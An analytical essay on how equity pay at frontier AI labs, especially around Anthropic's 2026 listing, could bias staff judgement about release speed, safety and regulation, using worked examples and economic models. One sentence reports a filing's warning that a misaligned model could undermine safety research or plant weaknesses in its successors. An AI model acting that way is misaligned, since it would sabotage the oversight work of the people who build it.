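# Equity wealth and AI researchers' incentives regarding speed and safety

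## How AI labs pay in shares and how large the fortunes are

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, pay their staff partly in salary and partly in equity, some form of ownership stake. The best-known labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, the AI lab of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Technology firms have paid in equity for decades. A young company short of cash can offer equity instead, and employees who own part of the company have a reason to want it to succeed. At the AI labs, many employees hold shares worth millions of dollars, and several hundred hold more than $100 million.

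Some AI lab employees who own shares in their company also judge whether a new model is safe to release, how fast to build the next one, and what to tell legislators and the public about the risks. Those judgements can change the share price, and with it the employees' own wealth. Determining whether the money affects their judgement requires evidence, and the first step is to establish what employees own, how much of it they have, and when they can turn it into cash.

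### From grant to sale

Suppose an engineer named Ruth joins a private AI lab, and the company grants her 48,000 options on top of her salary. An option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants it. Ruth's price is $3, roughly what a share is worth that day. If the shares later trade at $80, each option is worth $77. If they fall to $2, she leaves the options unused and loses no money.

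The options vest, meaning they become hers, over four years, with a one-year cliff. If she leaves in month eleven, she gets none of them. At the end of month twelve, a quarter of the grant, 12,000 options, vests at once, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. Four-year vesting with a one-year cliff is the common pattern at American technology firms, though terms vary.

Eighteen months in, the company gives Ruth a second grant on the same four-year schedule, this time of 8,000 restricted stock units. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once set conditions are met. Ruth pays nothing for the share, so the unit keeps some value even if the price drops a long way. Private companies often set two conditions: the employee must have worked long enough, and the company must have listed on a stock exchange or found a buyer. The second condition is there because an employee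 who received shares before there was a market for them would owe tax but couldn't sell the shares to pay it. Options can cause the same problem, and *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) describes staff at long-private companies who may owe tax on stock pay before they can sell any of it.

A tender offer relieves some of that pressure. It is an organised sale in which employees of a private company may sell some of their shares at a set price, either to outside investors or back to the company. In month thirty, Ruth's employer holds one at $20 a share and lets staff sell up to a fifth of their vested equity. She exercises 6,000 of her 30,000 vested options and sells the shares, making $17 on each, or $102,000 before tax.

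In month forty-two the company lists at $80. Ruth still has 42,000 options and 8,000 restricted stock units, together worth about $3.9 million. Of these, 6,000 options and half the units have not yet vested, so she would lose $782,000 if she resigned that day. Pay that an employee loses by leaving is called golden handcuffs. She also can't freely sell the part that has vested. Under the standard wording in Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's template for prospectuses, shares that come from options and restricted stock units are "restricted securities", which holders may sell to the public only after registration or under an exemption. She also faces a lock-up, a period after a listing during which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares.

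Suppose Ruth's lock-up prevents her from selling for six months, and the share price falls from $80 to $60 in that time. She loses $20 on each of her 50,000 options and units, or $1 million. The $102,000 from the tender offer is unaffected. Her exposure, the amount by which her wealth changes when her employer's share price changes, comes entirely from what she still holds. People who talk about "AI millionaires" tend to combine money from past sales with the value of equity still held, but the two are very different when it comes to incentives.

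OpenAI began as a non-profit, and for years its for-profit arm gave employees profit participation units, which were claims on future profits, instead of ordinary shares. The units did not trade on an exchange, so in practice each was worth whatever investors would pay at the next tender offer. OpenAI moved to ordinary equity when it restructured in 2025.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, nearly all of them new shares that the company sold to raise money (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the company's roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion between them, an average of about $44 million each (Fore, 2026).

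The $232 billion estimate can be reproduced from two counts that Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, took from the company's registration filing: around 1.8 billion employee options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and a little over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, each option was worth $80.09, so the options were worth about $144 billion. The other awards, at the full $83 each, were worth about $91 billion. The total is about $235 billion, which is close to the estimate given that the counts are rounded. The same calculation works at later share prices.

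| Share price | Options | Other awards | Total | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer) | $144bn | $91bn | $235bn | $44m |
| $97.17 (first close) | $170bn | $107bn | $277bn | $52m |
| $88.30 (second close) | $154bn | $97bn | $251bn | $47m |

Each $1 change in the share price moves the total by $2.9 billion, or roughly $550,000 per employee, so the average employee lost nearly $5 million on paper between the first close and the second. With an exercise price as low as $2.91, the options gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do.

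The average is only a rough guide, because counts like these normally include unvested awards and some of the awards may belong to people who have left. Holdings also vary very widely. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) gives estimates of about 5,100 staff with more than $1 million, nearly 2,800 with more than $10 million and around 600 with more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is only slightly more than half of 5,300, the median employee probably holds not much more than $10 million, about a quarter of the average. The top 600 must hold at least $60 billion in total, and quite possibly much more.

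Most of the difference is presumably due to when people joined. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, as IANS noted, so more than 4,000 of its employees at the listing had been there for under two years. On the usual four-year schedule, at least half of their first grant would not yet have vested. The company's valuation had risen from $58 billion around its first share buyback, in May 2025, to $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Two people doing the same job could therefore have very different fortunes if one got a grant in early 2025 and the other in mid-2026.

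Reports differ on how many employees passed $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, reported at least 400 early hires. A few days later, Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, reported 598 non-founder employees, a figure from the private-markets investment firm Hill. The "around 600" reported elsewhere looks like the same estimate rounded. The two figures are compatible because "at least 400" is a minimum. Both are outsiders' estimates, so 598 is less certain than its exactness suggests.

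A larger figure of $430 billion also circulated as the amount staff had gained overnight. It comes from an estimate that their holdings were worth $433 billion at the first day's close, which includes the seven co-founders, whose stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each at the offer price. The estimate also covers the full value of the holdings, most of which existed before the listing, so it can't be a single day's gain. Fore adds that the total dropped to about $350 billion once the shares fell back to $88. That is hard to reconcile with the share price, since a 9% fall would reduce $433 billion to about $392 billion.

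Outlets disagreed still more about what the whole company was worth at the first close. Cameron gave $1.27 trillion, while Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) gave nearly $1.8 trillion. The valuations differ because of the number of shares, since the price is undisputed. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer, a rise that Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) also reported. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes a count of 13.4 billion shares outstanding from the prospectus, which gives $1.30 trillion at the closing price. A value of $1.8 trillion requires about 18 billion shares, the count also implied by the much-quoted $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price. The larger count presumably includes shares that don't exist yet but will be created from options, restricted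 stock units and convertible notes. Cameron seems to have used both counts in one sentence, which put the company at over $2 trillion early in the day and $1.27 trillion by the close, although the share price fell only 13% from open to close. About $1.3 trillion is therefore right for the shares in existence. The estimates of staff wealth don't depend on the share count, because they use the price alone.

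Anthropic's lock-up was looser than most. Companies often bar insiders from selling for several months after a listing. Anthropic let non-founder employees sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. The prospectus, as reported by MarketWatch, allowed first-day sales of up to 315 million shares by non-founder directors and officers and by current and former employees and consultants. Those shares were worth $26 billion at the offer price. If they are a tenth of what the group holds, the whole pool is about 3.15 billion shares. That is slightly above the 2.9 billion awards in the sum above, which makes sense if some people had already turned options into shares. Nobody outside the company yet knows how much of the allowance staff used.

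Another 1.3 billion shares leave the lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and 1.7 billion more follow on the second full trading day after the annual results. Further releases come roughly every two weeks after each earnings report over the following year. Under the reported staff terms, an ordinary employee remains exposed to the share price on at least nine-tenths of their holding until early 2027, and on more than half for some time afterwards.

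The founders could not use the staff allowance, but they could sell in the offering, where existing holders sold 23.6 million shares, worth $1.96 billion at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders realised "nearly $2 billion", which matches that total. Split evenly, it would be about $280 million each, a little over 1% of what they own.

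Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provides for Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the co-founders, carries votes on certain limited matters and has no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the people with the most money tied to the share price can help overrule trustees who are meant to have no financial stake, and ordinary employees' incentives affect how the company is governed as well as their own daily work.

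### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its staff have relied on tender offers to sell their shares. Wilson, citing the technology news site The Information, counts at least eight share sales in five years, which brought employees more than $9 billion. Most of that came from one sale in October 2025, when, according to Reuters, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. In June 2026 the company was planning another tender offer at a valuation of $730 billion.

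Anthropic, the younger company, sold less this way. After the buyback of May 2025, it arranged one more sale in early 2026, when investors valued it at $350 billion. Sales at both companies together are estimated at $14 billion over the five years to June 2026. That total includes sales by early investors as well as early employees, so the staff's part is smaller. Anthropic's allowance for a single day in November was nearly twice the $14 billion.

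OpenAI's staff are still waiting for a public market. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing to 2027, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI was by then trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors had shown less interest than it hoped in a September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. A private company periodically agrees a share price with its investors, and employees can sell at that price when the company arranges a sale, whereas Anthropic employees can sell on their own once their shares are out of lock-up.

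Google DeepMind's researchers are in a third position. They hold Alphabet stock, which has traded publicly since Google's listing in 2004, so they can sell their shares more or less as soon as they vest. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising and has large businesses in cloud computing and video. A six-month delay to one AI model might badly hurt a company that sells little else, but it would presumably affect Alphabet's share price less. A DeepMind researcher with $5 million in Alphabet shares therefore probably has less money at stake in any one release than an Anthropic researcher with $5 million in Anthropic shares. How much less is hard to say, now that investors value Alphabet partly for its AI. DeepMind's staff also indirectly own a small part of Anthropic, their competitor, through their Alphabet shares. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina,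 2026) noted that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic at the listing, a stake worth around $180 billion at the first close.

### Suspicions and replies

Critics of the labs have three suspicions about equity. The first is that it encourages racing, which means developing or releasing AI faster than a lab otherwise would because competitors might get there first. Investors pay more for a lab that is ahead, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's own filing as tying the company's survival to automating AI research before its rivals do. The second is that shareholders will oppose regulation. A rule that delays releases or adds costs could take millions of dollars from a shareholder who is also advising, as an expert, on whether the rule is a good idea. That person could give biased advice without lying, by finding the arguments against the rule a little more convincing than they are.

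The last suspicion is that equity keeps employees silent about danger. An employee who says in public that the company's product is dangerous may lower the value of her own shares and her colleagues' shares. She may also fear losing her shares altogether. Until a public row in 2024, OpenAI's departure papers included a threat that leavers could lose equity that had already vested.

People who defend the labs' staff reply that the views came before the money. Many researchers joined already believing that powerful AI was coming soon and that careful people had better be the ones to build it, and the 2026 share price can't explain why someone hired in 2021 believed this. Anthropic also tries to hire people with such convictions. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company has asked candidates what they would do if the stock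 fell to zero, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about AI workers putting money before mission. His worry somewhat weakens the reply, at least for recent hires, who joined when everyone could see what the shares might be worth. Amodei and the other co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, which limits what they can spend on themselves, but the sum that reaches charity still grows with the share price.

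The other reply is that wealth gives independence. A researcher who lives on her salary has to think about the rent before she challenges her employer. An Anthropic employee with the average holding, if enough of it had vested, could have sold about $4.4 million of stock on the first day of trading, and one with the median holding about $1 million, both before tax. Either sum would pay for several years without a job, and a later fall in the share price would not reduce it. But both employees still held nine times as much in shares they could not yet sell.

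## How a shareholding could change what a researcher wants, believes or says

A researcher who owns nine times as much stock as she can sell has a reason to want the price to stay up. She might see that a delay would be safer and argue against it anyway, because it would cost her money. She may also come to believe that the model is safe because she has a financial interest in believing it, and then argue for release in good faith. Or she may think the release is a mistake and keep quiet to protect the value of her own shares or her colleagues'.

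Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a researcher is influenced by a desire for a higher share price, by her beliefs or by loyalty to colleagues who own shares, since all three make a delay less likely. Selling her shares should affect them differently, though. If she only wants a higher price, she loses that reason once she sells. A belief may well outlast the sale, and so may loyalty to colleagues who still hold shares.

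### Sold, vested and unvested shares

Ruth, the engineer in the earlier example, had three kinds of wealth when her company listed. One was the $102,000 from the tender offer, which might help her to resign but gave her no reason to care how the share price moved afterwards.

Ruth's vested but unsold equity was worth about $3.1 million. She keeps it if she leaves, though she may have to exercise her options within a few months, so it gives her little reason to stay. But it gives her a strong reason to want a high share price until she can sell. Resigning doesn't remove that reason, because a former employee who still holds shares loses money if her own warning lowers the price. If Ruth can sell in February, she gains from a January release that raises the price, even if the release leads to trouble in June.

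The unvested part, $782,000, depends on both the share price and her keeping her job. Each further month of work earns her options worth $77,000 at the listing price, and she loses the rest if a manager dismisses her. Unvested equity is therefore the kind most likely to keep an employee obedient. Giving it up is expensive but completely ends the conflict of interest. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety in 2026, left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation.

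### How much one employee has at stake in a decision

Suppose a lab is considering delaying a model, and the delay would cut the company's value by an illustrative 5%. An employee with Anthropic's average holding of $44 million would lose $2.2 million if the delay went ahead. But she rarely makes the decision herself, so her expected loss from arguing for the delay is $2.2 million multiplied by how much she raises the probability of the delay.

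If her memo raises the probability of the delay by 0.1 percentage points, she expects to lose $2,200. That is a small loss for someone with $44 million, equivalent to a fall of less than half a cent in an $83 share. A release evaluator with the same holding, whose job is to report whether the model is dangerous, might shift the probability by 20 percentage points, for an expected loss of $440,000. A co-founder with $19.9 billion who shifts it by 50 points expects to lose about $500 million.

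So direct self-interest is strong only for people with influence: executives, those who sign off releases, and perhaps a few experts whom legislators trust. If everyone else leans towards speed because of their shares, the bias has to work through belief or social pressure. But people without senior positions can sometimes have influence too. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios, and an employee who expects an audience of that size has more than $2,200 at stake.

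As a group, the evaluator's colleagues have far more reason to care about her opinion than she does. When she shifts the probability by 20 points, it costs her $440,000 and costs Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees about $2.3 billion in total.

### When options reward risk

An option holder can ignore any fall in the share price below the exercise price. Suppose an employee holds options with an exercise price of $80, the shares trade at $80, and a decision will send the price to $120 or $40 with equal probability. A shareholder would gain or lose $40 per share, breaking even on average. The employee would gain $40 per option or nothing, so the gamble is worth $20 per option to her. If the price could fall to $20 instead, shareholders would lose $10 per share on average, but the gamble would still be worth $20 per option to her.

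Most of Anthropic's employee options don't work like this. Their average exercise price is only $2.91, so with the shares at $83, a $40 rise or fall changes an option's value by $40, just as it would a share's. An option limits its holder's losses only if the share price falls by more than 96%, and even then the holder loses at most $2.91 less than a shareholder. Options granted recently, at close to the market price, would still reward risk.

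A share's value cannot fall below zero. If an AI system did damage worth many times the company's value, shareholders would lose only their shares, and other people would bear the rest of the cost. But someone with nearly all her wealth in one company presumably dislikes risking it, which pushes her towards caution.

### Work that is hard to measure

Pay can also shift effort even when nobody wants a dangerous release. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

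A second, more exact example of the mechanism is a building contractor working on someone's home. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not how careful or helpful he is. For a flat fee, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on care reduces the contractor's expected bonus, so he puts all of his time into speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best to pay only a flat fee, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk. More generally, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure.

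At a lab, benchmark scores, release dates and revenue are easy to measure. Safety is much harder to measure. If a test finds no dangerous behaviour, the AI model may be safe or the test may be poor. Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model applies only loosely to equity, because it covers pay that depends on the worker's own output, and one engineer's output barely moves the share price. A promotion for shipping a product would probably draw more of an engineer's time away from safety than her shares do. The economic model fits senior executives better, since the share price is a common measure of their performance.

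Holmstrom and Milgrom's work also contains an argument in favour of equity. An owner has a reason to look after an asset, so ownership can balance a strong reward for current output. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Shares in a lab, unlike a bonus for meeting a release date, give staff a stake in its long-term value, including whatever investors think a reputation for safety is worth.

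### What a shareholder loses in a disaster

A disaster that killed much of humanity could also kill the shareholder, making her money useless to her. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how much danger people should accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone.

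Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. Jones puts the current American figure at about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them but they would still lose everything by dying, so the figure rises and eventually reaches 10.

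How fast the value of a year of life rises depends on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. With a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), the value is 6 + log *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average. It reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as now, which takes 40 years, and by then the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. Society then stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

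Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing than poor ones to take such gambles. The same formulas apply to a lab employee who spends 4% of her $44 million each year, or $1.76 million, which is 44 times average consumption. A delay that takes 5% of her wealth cuts her spending by about 5% for life. On purely selfish grounds, the delay is worth it if it lowers her own risk of death by more than 5% divided by the value of a year of life.

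| Person | Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | Cut in risk of death that justifies a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption | 6 | 1 in 120 |
| 44 times average, risk aversion 1 | 9.8 | 1 in 200 |
| 44 times average, risk aversion 2 | 307 | 1 in 6,000 |

The researcher's influence over the decision doesn't affect which option she should prefer, because it scales the money and the danger equally. If she thinks hurrying would add 1 in 1,000 to her chance of dying, she should favour the delay if her risk aversion is 2 and oppose it if her risk aversion is 1. For the population as a whole, Jones (2025) finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most scenarios, even without counting the benefit to future generations.

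This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the employee as already rich, which fits the money from shares she has sold. Part of the value of shares she still holds depends on the company doing well, and she could gain much more from speed than the 10% a year that the model gives everyone. The argument also covers only dangers that might kill her, but most of the harm an AI product could do would fall on other people.

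The conclusion could reverse if AI also lengthens lives. In a second model by Jones, society either adopts the AI or does without it, and adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if the AI brings only faster growth, but 29% if it also halves the death rate. An employee who has all the money she needs, and who expects AI to cure the diseases likely to kill her, may be in more of a hurry than a poorer colleague who doesn't expect this.

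### How a company could come to share a belief

An employee has a selfish reason for caution only if she thinks the danger is real. She could come to think it isn't through a motivated belief, which is one she holds partly because it is pleasant or profitable. She would then see no conflict between safety and the value of her shares. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows how such beliefs could spread through an organisation.

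In his model, everyone in a joint project receives the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop putting in effort, or explain it away and carry on. Accepting it is accurate but unpleasant, because people have to live with their expectations until the outcome arrives. Denying it lets them stay hopeful for a while but leads to wasted effort. People deny more when hope matters more to them and when their mistakes harm them less. An engineer who can change the probability of a release by only 1 in 1,000 loses almost nothing by being wrong about it, and in the meantime she can feel good about her work and her shares.

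Whether denial spreads depends on how it affects other people. If a researcher's colleagues make the outcome worse by ignoring bad news, the truth becomes more painful for her because it includes the harm they are doing, and she is more tempted to deny it too. If their optimism benefits her, the truth is easier to bear and she has less need to deny it. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

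Some invented numbers show when a group can get stuck. Say that effort is worth +10 if the project is sound and −5 if it isn't, and that the chance of good news is 80%. Let *d* be the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues' effort instead of her own. Bénabou's condition is then

(1 − 0.8) × (10 + 5) < *d* × 5,

which holds when *d* is above 0.6. Beyond that point, if people's taste for hope is in a middle range, the same group with the same news could settle into either realism or denial. Each person's best response is to do what the others are doing.

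A large unsold shareholding raises *d*, since its value depends on what the whole company does, and a lock-up prevents the researcher from selling, which is the easiest way out. Bénabou finds denial more likely when members have more at stake in the group's outcome and fewer ways out. He expects it especially in ventures with new and complex technology, a generally profitable upside and a small chance of disaster. This describes a frontier lab fairly well, although his own examples include the space shuttle accidents and Enron. Worse news can end denial, because mistakes then do people more harm, but it can also deepen denial when their outcomes depend heavily on one another.

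Leaders have the most influence in this model. When a manager's mistakes hurt the staff much more than the staff's mistakes hurt the manager, the staff tend to adopt the manager's view of reality but have little influence on it themselves. A co-founder's $500 million interest in avoiding a delay could therefore affect the beliefs of engineers whose own direct interest is $2,200.

None of this proves that AI lab employees are in denial. Laboratory experiments, some of which Bénabou cites, have found that people's predictions lean towards the outcomes that would earn them money, but he knew of no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm. The mechanism also doesn't require equity, because specialised skills and a professional reputation tie people to an employer's success too, and AI researchers who own no shares have both.

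A researcher may also see the danger clearly and say nothing. In Bénabou's model, someone who brings up bad news after the others have committed themselves only spoils their hopes, and they may refuse to listen or punish her for it. He calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They would have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect dissenters, which he sees as the reason for whistleblower laws and appointed devil's advocates. The evaluator would still face this pressure if she sold her own shares, because her colleagues would still have their $2.3 billion at stake.

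### Two Anthropic employees on their own equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years researching AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. When he announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but accepted that some risk of distortion would remain.

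In the comments, Adam Scholl, who had earlier written *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, since equity could bias an employee's judgement and could also give the employee interests that differ from the world's. He thought both problems were worst among the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. Refusing the shares would remove much of the conflict, he thought, though an employee could still fear losing his salary. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted some of it for donations and some for his own security, freedom and family, and he decided to accept the equity for now and keep the question open.

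Drake Thomas defended holding equity more firmly. Thomas works at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Thomas had made a legally binding pledge to give half of the equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest, but conceded that money promised to charity is also a source of bias. It can even be the larger source. Thomas described a three-to-one company match for relatively early employees, on up to half their equity. If Anthropic makes that match in shares, an employee with $10 million who pledges half has $20 million going to charity and $5 million left for herself. A 5% fall in the share price then costs her causes $1 million and her $250,000. Thomas answered that colleagues had pledged far larger sums to similar causes, so nearly all of this motive would exist even if Thomas held no equity.

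Thomas also reported never noticing the value of the shares as a consideration when arguing inside the company for commercially costly measures. Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. That seems right, because employees might notice that they want a higher share price, but a motivated belief feels like any other belief. Thomas agreed that outsiders could reasonably suspect a bias, but was still sure that the equity was only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressures on an employee's judgement, and that friends, colleagues and a stable, high-status job mattered far more.

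A researcher with little say over releases can do little to change the value of their shares, which supports Thomas's view. That reasoning is less reassuring about Carlsmith, who helps decide how the company's main product behaves. The social pressure that Thomas considers much stronger may also come partly from equity, since nearly all of an employee's colleagues hold it.

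## How much lab share values depend on speed and light regulation

Arguing for a delay loses an employee money only if the delay lowers the share price. The 5% fall in the earlier example was an assumption. Anthropic's filings show what its managers think could damage the company, and market prices give some idea of what investors think. Neither gives a single figure for the fall, partly because a delay costs a lab much more if its rivals don't delay too.

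### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose the main risks to their business. They tend to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page registration statement that Anthropic published in October 2026. A warning there shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought an event possible and harmful, but not how likely or expensive they thought it was.

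Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that the models' capabilities might then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, concluded that pressure from public shareholders could increasingly put the company's commercial aims in conflict with its safety commitments. This is Mills's own conclusion, though it follows fairly directly from Anthropic's two statements.

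Anthropic also disclosed that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned model could undermine this work or plant weaknesses in its successors. In an amendment on 2 November, it said it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, those rules would apply to the work its share price most depends on.

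Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law doesn't force it to put its share price first. Anthropic states on the filing's cover that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its directors may therefore delay a model at the shareholders' expense. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School predicted that the shares would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors would then put pressure on the company.

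Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that. If he is right, a long delay might surprise people who bought the shares based on the filing.

A delay would cost Anthropic money partly because it has ordered computing in the expectation of growth and would still have to pay for it if sales stopped growing. Rijo reports purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, over roughly two decades. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills notes that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others.

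A release that goes wrong could also be expensive. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A delay that prevented such an incident might well be worth more to shareholders than it cost.

The political warnings concern a different danger, that the government might single Anthropic out. The company told investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", including enforcement that similar rivals might not face. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the company still expects to keep speaking out about AI policy. An employee with shares therefore has a reason to want colleagues to say less about safety in public, even if she thinks the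 rules they are asking for would cost the company very little.

### One lab slows alone

In the days after the listing, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales of the previous twelve months, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At that price, investors are paying almost entirely for growth. If Anthropic is a mature company worth five times its annual sales in five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year until then, its sales must grow about thirteenfold, or 67% a year, to justify the price.

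If Anthropic slows down alone, loses some customers to a rival with a better model, and sees its growth drop to 60% a year, its shares are worth 19% less today. If it keeps its customers and reaches the same sales six months late, they are worth 5% less. The assumptions are rough, but a lasting loss of market position clearly costs shareholders far more than a delay.

Anthropic's 2026 results give some indication of how falling behind rivals affects a lab. Based on figures in Rijo's report, its revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters, but by only 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by only about 4% when the revenue figure came out. Mowshowitz's explanation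 is that traders already knew its models had been comparing less well. If so, falling behind reduced Anthropic's value by more than 4% in total.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development unilaterally if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that promise with safety goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and at about $350 billion around the time it dropped the promise.

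Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave a different reason, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were pressing ahead. A lab with no shareholders might reason the same way, since its pause would do little good if a less careful lab took the lead. The policy change therefore fits both the financial and the strategic explanation. Mowshowitz takes the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded safety evaluators on its own, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

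### All labs slow together

If every lab waits six months, customers have no better model to switch to, so the loss should be nearer the 5% in the example than the 19%. It could be smaller, because the labs would keep selling their existing models. Computing contracts would add to the loss, but even if Anthropic paid for six months of computers and used none of them, the bill would be about $22 billion, or less than 2% of the company's $1.2 trillion value.

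An agreed slowdown might even raise profits, because a lab that doesn't need to keep up with its rivals can book computing earlier and pay less for it. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing booked at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That spending was the main cause of a $567 million operating loss. If the computing had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have made a small profit.

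Competition law exists partly because companies can gain at their customers' expense by agreeing to hold back. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the labs could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit doesn't show that a slowdown would be profitable, but it makes arranging one legally risky, even if the labs have good reasons.

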